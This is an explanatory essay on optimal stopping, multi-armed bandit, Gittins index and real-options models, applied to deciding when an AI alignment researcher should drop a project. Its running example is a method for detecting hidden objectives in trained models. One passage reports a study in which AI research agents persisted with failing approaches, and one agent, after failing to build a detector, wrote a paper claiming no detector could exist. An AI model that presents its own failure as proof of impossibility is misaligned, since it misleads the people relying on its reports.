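# When to abandon a research project: optimal stopping, bandit and real-options models applied to AI alignment

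## The decision to continue or quit, and what the models need to know

Optimal stopping, multi-armed bandits and real options are theories from statistics, operations research and economics that give rules for when to keep working on an uncertain project and when to drop it. Researchers developed them mostly with clinical trials, factories and company research in mind. Almost none of them wrote about AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The models apply to alignment only by analogy, and anyone who uses them there has to check each of their assumptions.

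At the end of each month, a researcher can continue her project for another month or quit and work on something else. If she puts off the decision, she is continuing. She can also spend time gathering information before she chooses, for instance by trying her method on a much smaller model or by working for two weeks on the step most likely to fail.

A researcher deciding whether to continue a project usually has little to go by. In INSEAD Knowledge's *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, Ilia Tsetlin, Kevin McCardle and Robert Winkler, who study decision-making, start with someone who is working on a risky project, has no reliable information about how close it is to completion, and can drop it at any time to look for a better one. She may quit too early and lose a reward that more work would have brought, or quit too late and lose time she could have spent on a better project.

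The evidence that thinking about research in this way makes anyone better at it is mostly anecdotal. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* that he had made little progress for over a year before he adopted such an approach, and that afterwards he completed a project every four months on average. He added that other changes contributed. His account covers only his own work and has no comparison group.

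### The ingredients

In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants to know whether a method can detect a trained model's hidden objectives, which are goals the model acquired in training that do not show in its ordinary answers.

Her project is feasible if enough work would make it succeed, and infeasible otherwise. Her belief, p, is the probability she currently gives to the project being feasible, which starts at 30%. The success rate, λ, is the chance per month of success if the project is feasible. She thinks a feasible project of this sort takes 8 months on average, so λ is 1/8, or 0.125 a month. These two numbers are easy to confuse. "This is a long shot" can mean that the method probably doesn't work at all, or that it works but will take years to get right, and the two call for different decisions.

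The reward, R, is the value of success, measured in months of ordinary research work. She sets R at 40, meaning she would give up 40 months of her usual output to have a working detector. Each month on the project has a cost of 1 because it replaces one ordinary month. This cost already accounts for her outside option, the best use of her time if she drops the project, so she should not subtract that option again. If a colleague offers her work worth 1.5 times her usual work, the monthly cost rises to 1.5 and the project looks worse, although nothing about the project has changed. She adds any large computing bills to the cost, converted into the same unit.

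The last input is the discount rate, the rate at which a reward loses value by coming later, including the risk that it comes too late to matter. The choice of rate matters a good deal for an eight-month project. A reward of 40 that arrives in eight months is worth about 36.9 today at a rate of 1% a month, but only 26.8 at 5%.

### Why past spending drops out

That list leaves out what has already been spent on the project. Suppose the researcher has already put in eight months. Those months are subtracted from the value of both continuing and quitting, so they cannot affect which is larger. Scully and Terenin (2025) apply this principle in passing in *The Gittins Index*, a tutorial on bandit theory. In their worked example, a decision-maker can pay to open boxes that may hold a prize, and she has already found a prize of 10 in one of them. They leave out the price of opening that box because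 she has already paid it, and compare only the prize of 10 with the cost and possible contents of the boxes still closed.

Past work still matters through what it leaves behind. It has changed the researcher's belief about the project. It may have produced code or data that would be useful elsewhere, which gives the project a salvage value, the worth of an unfinished project when work on it stops. It may also have reduced the time or money needed for the next experiment. These are all facts about the present, so they belong in the calculation. A researcher who says she can't stop now because she has built the whole test suite may be making a fair point about what the next step requires, or she may just be attached to the eight months she has spent. One way to tell is to ask whether she would take over the project today, as it stands, if somebody else had done the work.

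*For Project Managers, Fewer Reviews Might Yield Timelier Decisions*, by Long, reports from earlier research that people tend to delay abandoning projects, and gives attachment to what they have already put in as a main reason. AI systems can also fail to quit. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two AI agents worked on open research questions and kept getting negative AI reviews of their work. They reran experiments and added robustness checks, but neither dropped its approach and started again, although both had the tools to do so. After its early attempts to build a detector failed, one agent wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. This is not clear evidence of sunk-cost reasoning in machines, and the setup may explain part of the behavior, because it required a paper and gave no option to abstain.

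### How belief falls while nothing happens

A month passes and the detector does not work. How far should the 30% fall?

A feasible project succeeds with probability λ dt in a short stretch of time dt, so it gets through that stretch without success with probability 1 − λ dt. Over t months there are t/dt such stretches, so the probability of no success is (1 − λ dt)^(t/dt), which approaches e^(−λt) as the stretches get shorter. If λ is 1/8 per month, the average time to success is 8 months, and e^(−1), or about 37%, of feasible projects would still not have succeeded by then. For an infeasible project, the probability of no success is 1 at any date.

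Seen from the start, then, "feasible, but no success by month t" has probability p·e^(−λt), and "infeasible" has probability 1 − p. A researcher without a success by month t must be in one of these two situations. By Bayes' rule her new belief is the share of the first in the total:

p_t = p·e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λt))

For the running example:

| Months without success | Chance that a feasible project is still unfinished | Chance of seeing no success at all | Belief that the project is feasible |
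|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 93.4% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 88.2% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 36.8% | 81.0% | 13.6% |

Eight months with no results roughly halve her belief. The drop is no larger because even at the start she had an 81% chance of reaching month 8 without success. In the other 19% of cases, she succeeds by then and her belief rises to 100%. Her belief is therefore more likely to fall than to rise, but the rise would be larger. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average to her original 30%, so she cannot expect her belief to fall on average.

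Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give the same rule for a single instant, dp = −λp(1 − p)dt. At 30% the belief falls by about 2.6 percentage points a month, and at 13.6% by 1.5. It falls fastest at 50%, and someone who is already nearly sure, in either direction, learns little from another quiet month.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) uses the formula for the probability that one approach to a problem is valid, and it measures t in effort rather than calendar time, which is worth copying. If the researcher spent half her time on the project for eight months, she should enter t = 4, and her probability that the approach is valid should still be 20.6%.

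One of the formula's strong assumptions is that a feasible project has the same chance of success in every month, so that after eight months of work the average time remaining is still eight months. Few people experience their projects that way. If the researcher needs half a year to build her test models before she can run the method, the lack of results in those six months is not evidence about feasibility, and she should count the months from when success first becomes possible.

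A more troublesome assumption is that she knows λ. If she had thought that a feasible project takes 4 months on average, her belief that the project is feasible would have fallen to 5.5% after eight months without success. With an average of 16 months, it would still be 20.6%. Wu's paper is about this ambiguity over whether a failure means that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard and valid approaches are slow to succeed.

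Suppose she gives equal chances to 4 months and 16 months. After eight months without success, her belief that the project is feasible is 13.7%, almost exactly what it was when she was sure of 8 months. After sixteen months it is 7.6%, against 5.5% with the known rate. Uncertainty about the pace makes her belief fall more slowly in the long run, but the project can still become less worth pursuing, because the feasible cases that survive are mostly slow ones. At month 8, if the project is feasible, there is an 82% chance that it is of the 16-month sort, and her current chance of success is about 1.3% a month instead of 1.7%.

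### Three families of models

Optimal stopping is the problem of choosing when to end a process while observing it. A researcher can use it to decide how long to continue a project. The answer is often a stopping threshold, a level of confidence in the project below which quitting is better than continuing.

Multi-armed bandit models are used to decide which project should get the next month of work. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, who learns what each machine pays only by playing it. Under certain conditions, the best choice is the project with the highest Gittins index, a number computed for each project separately.

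A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a later step such as expanding or abandoning a project. Real-options theory is used to calculate what that right is worth, and therefore how much to pay now for a pilot study that keeps the choice open. *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (Kwon and Lippman, 2010) models a firm that runs a small pilot and at each moment can continue it, leave for good, or make an irreversible investment to expand. The paper cites the steel maker Nucor, which built a pilot plant for an untried casting technology in 1989 and, after the pilot succeeded, built several more plants from 1992 on.

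The families of models overlap, and they differ mainly in the questions they are used to answer. Cripps and his co-authors treat a single continue-or-quit decision as a bandit problem with one risky arm and one safe one, and Kwon and Lippman solve their real-options model as an optimal stopping problem.

The oldest of these ideas comes from statistics. Kwon and Lippman credit Abraham Wald (1945) with pioneering sequential testing, in which the tester decides after each observation whether to take another. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which values a position by the best move available from it, and that move by the position it leads to. The bandit problem had a reputation for being hopeless. Scully and Terenin retell Peter Whittle's story of a well-known colleague who, when asked how he would respond to news of a solution, said it was not the kind of problem that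 can be solved. John Gittins, whose doctoral thesis was about allocating resources in chemical research, found the solution in the 1970s, and the economist Martin Weitzman found the corresponding rule for the problem of the closed boxes. Real options came from finance. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published the standard theory for pricing options on shares, and Stewart Myers later coined the term "real option" for similar rights in business investment.

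### What sets many alignment projects apart

The models need numbers, and alignment has few finished projects to estimate them from. A drug company can look up how many of its past compounds reached the market and how long they took. The researcher with the detector has perhaps a handful of comparable attempts, so her 30% and 8 months are judgements, and she should check whether different estimates would change her decision.

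Success is also hard to recognise. It is usually clear whether a proof is complete, but the detector is meant to find objectives that nobody put there on purpose, and she has no answer key for those. She can train models with planted objectives and count how many the method finds. A good score makes her more confident in the method without proving that it works, and a bad score may be the fault of the test. Her confidence can therefore rise or fall with each inconclusive result, whereas the formula above allows only for success or no news.

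The project may also have a deadline. If the method has to be ready before developers deploy a far more capable system, a success the month after deployment may be worth very little. A steady discount rate can represent a constant hazard (a fixed chance per month that some outside event makes the project useless), but not a date after which the reward drops to nothing.

Finally, the results benefit everyone, which changes what R means. In the model of Cripps and colleagues, several players face the same kind of risky project and see each other's results, so each is tempted to let the others take the risk of trying it. Their examples include academics who pursue a common research agenda. In the symmetric equilibrium, all players give up at the same belief as a lone player would, so ten groups do no more experimenting in total than one group would alone. The published version, Keller, Rady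 and Cripps (2005), finds too little experimentation in every equilibrium in which the players act only on their current beliefs.

In the running example, a researcher who sets R by her own career will therefore quit earlier than is good for the field, and the 40 ought to include what a working detector is worth to other people. Failed attempts are also valuable, at least if others hear of them. The players in the model see every failure, but a real research group that never learns of the eight fruitless months will start the same project at 30%, when the evidence already supports only 14%.

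## How long to give one project before looking for another

Each month without success lowers the researcher's belief that her detector is feasible, so at some point she should quit. When she should do so depends on what she would do instead. She might go back to ordinary work, which has the same value whatever happens on the project, or look for another project of the same kind, which could also turn out to be infeasible.

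### Going back to ordinary work

In a short stretch of time dt, the detector succeeds with probability p·λ·dt, so the expected gain from continuing is p·λ·R·dt. In exchange, she gives up dt months of ordinary work. She should therefore continue while p·λ·R is above 1 and stop when it falls to 1. With λ at 0.125 and R at 40, her stopping threshold is p = 1/(0.125 × 40) = 20%. Her belief starts at 30% and, by the updating formula, reaches 20% after 4.3 months without success.

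Deciding by the next moment alone is often a mistake, because a month that doesn't pay for itself can still bring information that makes later months worthwhile. Here it can't. The only news the project can bring is success, which ends it, and until then her belief can only go down. If next week isn't worth the effort by itself, no later week will be either. (A project that can produce encouraging partial results needs a different rule.)

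The table shows the results of fixing different time limits at the start. The last column is the expected reward minus the expected time spent, both measured in months of ordinary work.

| Time limit (months) | Chance of success within the limit | Average months spent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 4.3 | 12.5% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 15.8% | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 19.0% | 7.1 | 0.5 |
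| 12 | 23.3% | 10.3 | −0.9 |

She should drop an unfinished project at 4.3 months, even though a feasible one takes 8 months on average. At that point 58% of feasible projects would still be unfinished, and one in five of the projects she drops would have succeeded if she had kept going, but she can't tell which ones. Stopping at 6 months instead loses her only about a tenth of a month, but staying for a year turns a project worth starting into one that loses almost a month.

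The inputs affect the result much more. If the reward is 80 instead of 40, the threshold falls to 10% and the limit rises to 10.8 months. If a feasible project takes 16 months on average instead of 8, the threshold is 40%, which is above her starting belief of 30%, so she shouldn't start. The colleague's offer of work worth 1.5 times her usual work raises the threshold to exactly 30%, so she gains nothing by starting the detector. If her starting belief were 50%, the limit would be 11.1 months.

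### Looking for another project

Most researchers who drop a project start looking for another idea rather than going back to work of known value. In *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One* (2018), the paper behind the INSEAD article, McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler ask how long a firm should work on an uncertain project if its only alternative is to search for a new one. They calculate the value of that search from the same model instead of assuming it, because the next project will also take time to find and may also fail.

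Their model includes discounting and projects that fail visibly. Without these, the rule takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the researcher searches for one month on average, works on what she finds for at most T months, and then searches again, whether she succeeded or gave up. Each round succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−λT)), where p is now her belief at the start of a project. An infeasible project uses up all T months and a feasible one may end early, so the average working time in a round is (1 − p)T + (p/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)). Over many rounds, her average gain per month is

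g = R × (chance of success in a round) / (search time + average working time).

She gains g per month on average by following the routine, so she gives up g for each month she spends on the current project. The earlier rule still holds with g in place of 1, so she should stop when her current belief times λ times R has fallen to g.

Write x for λT, the time limit as a multiple of the average completion time, and s for the average search time divided by the average completion time. Setting the two sides equal gives

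p·e^(−x) / (1 − p + p·e^(−x)) = p(1 − e^(−x)) / (s + (1 − p)x + p(1 − e^(−x))).

R and λ have cancelled. After cross-multiplying, the term p·e^(−x)(1 − e^(−x)) appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves

e^x = 1 + x + s/(1 − p).

Sadler (2017) derives an equivalent equation differently in *Dead Ends*. His agent has one problem to solve and tries ideas one at a time. Each idea is good with the same probability, and after abandoning one, the agent has to wait for the next. Sadler finds the time limit for each idea that minimises the average total time until one works. Without discounting, this is equivalent to maximising the average gain per month.

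If searching for a project takes one month and completing a feasible one takes eight, s is 0.125. The table compares the resulting limits with those for a researcher who would return to ordinary work.

| Belief at the start | Limit if she would search again (months) | Belief when she quits | Limit if she would return to ordinary work (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 | 3.2% | does not start |
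| 10% | 3.9 | 6.4% | does not start |
| 30% | 4.3 | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 34.7% | 11.1 |
| 70% | 6.3 | 51.4% | 17.9 |

The two limits at 30% agree by coincidence. With R at 40, a researcher who spends her career on projects like the detector gains the equivalent of almost exactly 1.0 month of ordinary work per month. If R were 80, she would have 10.8 months before going back to ordinary work but still 4.3 before searching again.

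At 30% and a limit of 4.3 months, she needs about eight projects and 40 months, on average, for each success. The average would be 56 months with a one-month limit, because she would spend half her time searching, and 48 months with a one-year limit. She doesn't need a precise limit, since anything between 3 and 6 months keeps the average within about a month of the best.

### Why the chance of success hardly matters

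Raising the starting belief from 5% to 50% raises the limit only from 3.8 to 5.1 months. McCardle and his co-authors report the same pattern from their fuller model. Their abstract says the stopping time rises with the chance of success, and their article for INSEAD Knowledge describes it as insensitive to that chance while the chance stays below about 50%. They write in the article that the researcher needs to know how fast her searches turn up new projects and how fast she usually completes one.

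If projects start with a low chance of success, such as 5%, the exact chance has little effect on when a researcher should switch, because it reduces the value of her current project and of a new one in about the same proportion. When her starting belief p is small, her belief after t months without success is close to p·e^(−λt), which is a fraction e^(−λt) of its starting value, whatever p was. This approximation fails when p is high. A researcher who starts at 70% loses confidence more slowly, because most feasible projects are also unfinished after a few months, so she can stay longer before a new project looks better.

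When the belief is low, T is roughly the square root of 2 × search time × completion time, because e^x is close to 1 + x + x²/2 for small x. With a search time of one month and a completion time of eight, the formula gives 4 months, slightly more than the exact answer. Because of the square root, an error in either time changes the limit by a smaller proportion. At a belief of 30%, doubling the search time from one month to two lengthens the limit from 4.3 months to 5.9.

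The search time has to include all the work needed before the project can succeed. If the researcher needs a month to find an idea and another three to build test models, she should enter 4 months. Her limit is then 8 months from the day the test models are ready. A project with a long setup deserves a longer trial because its replacement would need a setup too, even though the time already spent on setup is gone. If the next project can use the same test models, the search time goes back to one month and she should leave sooner.

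McCardle and his co-authors also find that the stopping time is longer when infeasible projects fail visibly at a higher rate. This follows from Bayes' rule. If an infeasible detector would have shown a fatal flaw once every 16 months on average, a quiet month is also weak evidence that there is no such flaw. Her odds that the project is feasible then fall half as fast, and a researcher with ordinary work to go back to reaches her 20% threshold after 8.6 months instead of 4.3. If flaws came to light as fast as successes, she would learn nothing about feasibility from a quiet month. A higher discount rate also lengthens the stopping time in their model.

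The value of the whole line of work depends heavily on the chance of success, unlike the time limit. A researcher whose projects each have a 5% chance of success should give each one 3.8 months, if she works on such projects at all. But each month she spends on them is worth only 0.16 months of ordinary work, so she would be much better off doing ordinary work. At a 50% chance, each month is worth 1.73 months of ordinary work, and she should carry on. A researcher who only considers when to switch projects can follow an excellent time limit for years in a field she should have left.

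The limit is also independent of R only under certain conditions. The derivation assumes that every month costs the same, whether the researcher is searching or working. In Sadler's model, the agent bears a cost only while working on an idea, and he discounts the future. A larger reward then makes him stay longer with each idea, as does greater impatience. This could matter for alignment experiments that need a lot of paid computing time, since reading and talking to colleagues need almost none. If the reward is small, the researcher should then give up sooner and spend more of her time reading and talking to colleagues. The published version, *Dead ends* (Sadler 2021), adds that larger rewards also lead researchers to work on lower-quality ideas. Whether a funder should want that depends on the benefits to other people. The paper favours subsidies if those benefits are large and fairly certain,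 and taxes if they come mostly from the best ideas.

### When the next project would be different

The chance of success drops out of the calculation only because the next project is assumed to be like the current one. It matters a great deal when the alternative is ordinary work, as the last column of the table shows. In that case, a researcher with a 10% chance of success shouldn't start, and one with a 50% chance should stay for most of a year.

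The value of the alternative matters just as much when the next project would be a search of another kind. Suppose the detector starts at 30% and everything else the researcher could find would start at 5%. If she cannot switch to ordinary work, perhaps because her grant covers only this kind of research, leaving the detector gets her only 5% projects, which are worth 0.16 a month. She should then continue until her belief falls to 3.2%, which takes 20.6 months. If instead her group has a supply of 50% ideas, which are worth 1.73 a month, her threshold is 35%, so she should drop the same detector at once.

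So a researcher needs a realistic view of what else she could find, and people seem to be bad at judging this when they have their first big idea. In *The Feeling of Idea Scarcity*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022) describes Alice, who spends months on her first promising idea and then explains away each sign that it doesn't work. He attributes her emotional attachment to a belief that she has no other good ideas. Someone who expects to take 6 months to find the next idea should stay longer, up to a limit of 9.4 months for a 30% project. But if Alice has never looked for a second idea, she has no basis for the 6-month estimate.

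His advice is to leave the attachment alone and look for other promising ideas, without dropping the first one yet. In the model, this gives the researcher an estimate of her search time and also shortens the search, since she will already have ideas when she needs one. The essay relies on stories and personal experience, and it doesn't describe everybody. One commenter replied that he has the opposite problem and drops his ideas much too easily. The relevant figure for him is the 56 months that a researcher needs for a success if she gives each project only one month.

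### When each failure makes the remaining attempts more promising

Benkert and Letina (2025), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, object to the idea that there is a right time to give up. They open with the example of malaria. After Alphonse Laveran discovered the parasite that causes it in 1880, researchers had to find out how it passes from one person to another. The carrier could have been soil, water, a bird or a mosquito. Finding nothing in the soil would have been a reason to worry that their methods couldn't detect the parasite at all. But if the methods worked and the parasite lived in only one of these places, finding nothing in the soil would have made each of the others more likely.

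Their model has a continuous range of possible approaches, numbered from 0 to just under 1. The cost of examining an approach rises continuously with its number and grows without bound as the number approaches 1. With probability p, exactly one approach achieves the goal, and all are equally likely to be the one. Otherwise, none does. In each period the searcher chooses which approaches to examine, pays for each, and learns whether it works. A success is worth v, and the searcher discounts the future.

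After a researcher has examined a share l of the range of approaches without success, her belief that the goal is achievable falls from p to p(1 − l)/(1 − pl). But the chance of success for each remaining approach rises by a factor of 1/(1 − pl). If p is 30% and she has examined half the range, her belief that any approach will work is down to 17.6%, while each remaining approach is 18% more likely to succeed than it was at the start.

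They prove that if such a search is worth starting, it is never right to stop before a success. The searcher examines cheap approaches before expensive ones, because the other order would cost more for the same chances. She also never pauses, since that would only delay a search worth doing. They then only have to rule out that she searches up to some last period and quits.

Suppose there were a last period in which she examined approaches. She would examine them up to the one whose expected value just equals its cost. Some approaches would remain beyond that one, because costs grow without bound toward the end of the range. If all her attempts failed, every remaining approach would become more promising by a definite amount. The next approach costs only slightly more than the last one she examined, so it would now be worth examining in another period, which contradicts the assumption.

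With probability 1 − p, nothing works and the search goes on forever. If p is 30%, the chance of this is 70%. In McCardle and his co-authors' model, a searcher may also intend never to stop, but if new projects keep arriving with the same chance of success, one of them eventually succeeds.

Endless search takes much less effort than its name suggests, because the searcher does less in each round. In an example that is not from the paper, let p be 30%, let v be 40, and let an approach at position j take 6/(1 − j) of effort, with value and effort both measured in months of ordinary work. A searcher who looks only one round ahead examines 50% of the range in the first round. If that fails, she goes on to 57.5%, then to 58.6%, and she never gets past 58.8%. Her expected net gain is 1.8 months in the first round, less than two working days in the second, and about twenty minutes in the third.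 A searcher who looks further ahead would take smaller steps, because an early success would spare her the later ones.

### The alarm clock

Benkert and Letina use their result to argue that setting an "alarm clock" to end a project on time may be short-sighted. According to them, McCardle and his co-authors suggest the alarm clock because people in practice often search for longer than seems optimal. But a manager who sees years of failed attempts may take the researcher for stubborn, when the researcher has correctly concluded that the remaining approaches have become more promising. Benkert and Letina recommend that outside decision-makers be cautious about ending projects, and that anyone studying the question record how intensively people search as well as whether they are still searching.

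This objection to time limits is weaker than it first appears. In their model, the searcher examines each approach once, which settles it, and never goes back. Only the search across approaches goes on forever. McCardle and his co-authors limit the time spent on a single project that might still succeed with more. Both results can hold for the same researcher, who can give each attempt four months and never give up on the goal.

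The result also requires that she can reduce her effort without limit. A researcher who has to keep up with the literature and maintain her code spends some effort every month before she examines anything. She should stop once another round would gain her less than that fixed effort is worth, which in the numerical example would happen after one or two rounds. A funder deciding whether to pay a full salary for another year should in practice end a search that merits only a few hours a month. The objection still supports keeping the problem in mind and trying another approach once one requires little effort.

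Finally, the assumption that exactly one approach works matters. *Managing Multiple Research Projects* (Francetich, 2015) studies a simpler case, in which exactly one of two projects can succeed and the decision-maker doesn't know which. If a researcher were sure that exactly one of two detectors must work and gave them equal chances, eight months without success on one would lower its probability of working to 27% and raise the other's to 73%. She would then have a good reason to switch detectors, but no reason to abandon both. If both could be infeasible for the same reason, she might have to abandon both.

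### A single method or a whole agenda

The detector is a single method, so she can apply the threshold or the time limit to it directly. An agenda, meaning a series of related attempts at one goal, is harder to judge because the decision depends on how one failure affects the next attempt's chance of success. The table compares three cases in which the first attempt has a 30% chance of success and any failure is conclusive. In the middle column, there is a 90% chance that exactly one of three approaches works, and otherwise none does. In the last column, every approach depends on a shared assumption that has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 50% chance of working.

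| Failed attempts so far | Next attempt works: unrelated attempts | Next attempt works: at most one of three can | Next attempt works: shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 43% | 21% |
| 2 | 30% | 75% | 14% |

McCardle and colleagues' time limit is right for unrelated attempts. If at most one approach can work, the researcher should start with the one that needs the fewest resources, work upward, and expect to continue after a failure. If the attempts share an assumption, she should set a limit on the whole agenda as well as on each attempt. If she can go back to ordinary work, her threshold is 20%, and after two failures the next attempt would start below it.

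Many alignment agendas probably belong in the last column. Methods for detecting hidden objectives, for example, may differ a lot and still all assume that such an objective leaves a readable trace in the model. If three of them fail because there is no trace, a fourth has little chance. The middle column fits a narrower search, where the researcher already knows the trace exists and has to find where in the model it is. Before each attempt, she can tell which case she is in by asking whether a failure would make her more or less keen on the next one. It is better to write the answer down then, because after a failure anyone who wants to continue will be tempted to choose the middle column.

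Wu covers the case where the attempts share an unknown difficulty. When the difficulty is known, the solver in his model, as in Sadler's, gives each approach a fixed amount of effort and never returns to it. When it is unknown, the failure of a second approach makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and therefore that the first approach was valid but slow. The solver then returns to the first approach, and the total effort each approach should get before the solver starts a new one rises with the number already tried. In one of Wu's examples, rescaled so that a valid approach takes 6 months on average if the problem is easy and 12 if it is hard, the solver spends almost 13 months on the first approach and the same on the second, then splits another month and a half between the two before starting a third. Even this brief return is a reason to leave an abandoned project in a state that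 someone can pick up again.

Wu's solver keeps inventing new approaches indefinitely if a hard problem can still be solved, but if "hard" means impossible, it invents only up to a maximum number. Benkert and Letina's searcher never stops, even though their model also allows for an impossible goal. The difference comes from how the approaches are related. Wu's solver can always invent another approach at the same cost, but each failure is evidence that the next one will fail too. Benkert and Letina's searcher works through a fixed range that contains at most one answer, so each failure leaves fewer places where the answer could be.

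## Choosing among several projects with the Gittins index

The time limits above suit a researcher who drops one project and then looks for another. But many researchers have several unfinished projects and can switch between them, so each month they have to decide which to work on.

In the standard multi-armed bandit, the researcher works on one project each month. That project yields a reward that depends on its current state, and its state may then change, while the others stay the same. Ten projects with ten possible states each have ten billion combinations of states, and a direct calculation would have to find the best choice for every one. With the Gittins index, the researcher calculates only a hundred numbers, one for each state of each project.

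Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market*, defines a project's index as the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that any stopping rule can achieve:

index = max over stopping rules of E[Σ β^t × (reward in month t)] / E[Σ β^t]

Both sums run from the current month until she stops under the rule. β is the value today of a reward of 1 received a month later, for instance 0.95.

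Suppose a researcher can run a one-month pilot study that has no value of its own. The pilot has a 50% chance of opening up a line of work in which each month is worth 4 months of ordinary work, for as long as she likes. Otherwise it leads nowhere. If she had to stay with the project whatever the pilot showed, the ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time would be 38/20, or 1.9. The best rule is to stop after a bad pilot. This leaves the expected reward at 38, because the months she skips would have produced nothing, but it cuts the expected discounted time from 20 months to 10.5. The index is therefore 38/10.5, or about 3.6, so she should run the pilot before she settles for a project that is certain to yield 3 a month.

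### Why the highest index comes first

Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, proved with almost no algebra that working on the project with the highest index is optimal. *bandit theory part i* (2016) outlines the argument, in which a landlord charges the researcher a fee for every month she works on a project, and she may stop whenever she likes. She would expect a profit at a low fee and refuse to start at a high one. The fair fee is the highest at which she is still willing to work, and at that fee the best she can do is break even. This fee equals the Gittins index because, under the best stopping rule, the reward minus the fee times the time worked is zero, so the fee is the ratio of reward to time.

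After bad results the fee is too high, and she would quit. Suppose the landlord then lowers it to the new fair level, which is just enough to keep her working, but leaves it unchanged after good results. The fee now never rises, and she still can't do better than break even. She breaks even if she never leaves a project while it is worth more than its fee. If she leaves one sooner, she makes a loss, because she gives up the good months that would have offset her losses in the bad ones.

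Now suppose she has several projects, each with its own fee. Under any schedule, she can't expect to earn more in rewards than she pays in fees, so her expected rewards can't exceed the largest total of fees she could pay. Each project's fee can only fall, and it depends on how much she has worked on that project, not when. Discounting makes early fees count for more, so she pays the largest total by always working on the project with the highest current fee.

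Someone who always works on the project with the highest index follows this schedule. She also never leaves a project that is worth more than its fee, because a project that has improved since she chose it still has the highest index. She therefore breaks even, so her rewards equal the largest possible total of fees, and no other schedule can earn more.

### The detector and a proof

When a project can only get worse as she works on it, which Heckman calls the deteriorating case, its index is its current reward. The detector fits this case because its expected reward, p·λ·R per month, falls with each month without success, and there is no further reward after a success. Its index is 0.3 × 0.125 × 40 = 1.5, whatever the discount rate. Her stopping threshold for a single project is the belief at which this index falls to 1, the value of ordinary work.

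Suppose she could also try to prove that a certain training method never produces hidden objectives. She thinks there is a 60% chance that such a proof is feasible. A feasible proof would take 24 months on average and be worth 50, so the proof's index is 0.6 × 50/24 = 1.25. She should start with the detector, even though it is half as likely to work and has a smaller reward, because a feasible detector takes a third of the time.

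| Months of work on the project without success | Index of the detector | Index of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.99 |

After two months of work on the detector, its index has fallen to 1.25, the same as that of the untouched proof. From then on she should divide her time so that the two indices stay equal. The detector's index falls between five and six times as fast per month of work, so she should at first give it about 15% of her time and the proof 85%. If neither project succeeds, both indices reach 1 after about 16 months, 4.3 spent on the detector and 11.7 on the proof, and she should then go back to ordinary work.

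The order matters less here than one might expect from the theorem. At a discount rate of 1% a month, working on the detector up to its limit and then on the proof gives her a total gain worth 2.21 months of ordinary work. The reverse order gives 2.17, so choosing the wrong order would lose her less than a working day. At 5% the totals are 1.84 and 1.68. If she can collect both rewards, the order changes only how soon she gets them, and stopping each project at the right time matters more.

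The formula p·λ·R also undervalues a project whose success would lead to more successes. In Keller and colleagues' model, a good project keeps producing results after the first breakthrough. Suppose a working detector would lead to another result worth 40 every 8 months on average, or 5 a month. Their stopping threshold, solved for the value of the alternative, gives an index of p × 5 × (1 + μ)/(p + μ), where μ is the discount rate divided by λ. At a discount rate of 5% a month, μ is 0.4, and the detector's index at p = 30% is 3.0 instead of 1.5. A researcher who sees her project as the start of a field should use this formula if she really believes the later results would follow.

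### When only the best result counts

Sometimes several projects serve the same purpose, and the researcher will use only the best result. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves this problem using closed boxes, each with an opening cost and an uncertain prize. The searcher opens as many as she likes and keeps one prize.

Suppose the researcher needs a monitoring tool. Adapting an old one would take 1 month and certainly produce a tool worth 10. A new design would take 2 months and have a 20% chance of producing a tool worth 30, but would otherwise produce nothing. Considered separately, adapting the old tool has an expected net gain of 9 and the new design has one of 4.

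Weitzman gives each option a reservation value, which is the value of the tool she would already need to have to be indifferent between trying the option and stopping. If she had a tool worth 9, adapting the old one would improve on it by 1, which equals the cost, so adapting has a reservation value of 9. If she had a tool worth 20, the new design would have a 20% chance of improving on it by 10. The expected gain of 2 again equals the cost, so the new design has a reservation value of 20. For an option that either succeeds or yields nothing, the reservation value is R − c/p, where R is the payoff from success, p is its probability and c is the cost. Weitzman's rule is to try the option with the highest reservation value first, and to stop once the best result so far exceeds the reservation values of all untried options.

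She should therefore try the new design first and adapt the old tool only if that fails. Her expected gain is −2 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (10 − 1) = 11.2. If she adapted the old tool first, she would have a tool worth 10, which is below the new design's index of 20, so she would still try the new design. Her expected gain would then be −1 − 2 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. The difference is 0.2 because trying the new design first gives her a 20% chance of saving the month it takes to adapt the old tool.

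In Weitzman's own example, a research department can develop either of two production technologies. It should develop the riskier one first, for an expected value of 56.3 rather than 55.9, even though the other costs less, takes half as long and has a higher average payoff. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem*, rework the example without discounting and get reservation values of 140 for the risky technology and 70 for the safe one. They also note that the reservation value is a special case of the Gittins index. The reservation value expresses an option's value as a lump sum, whereas the index in the detector example is a rate per month.

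The rule favours long shots because the searcher can fall back on another option. How bad a failure is doesn't affect the order as long as she can ignore the result and carry on. If she has time for only one option, she should adapt the old tool. When all the options would bring the same reward, she should first try the one with the highest chance of success per month of work. This is useful for ordering several methods with the same goal.

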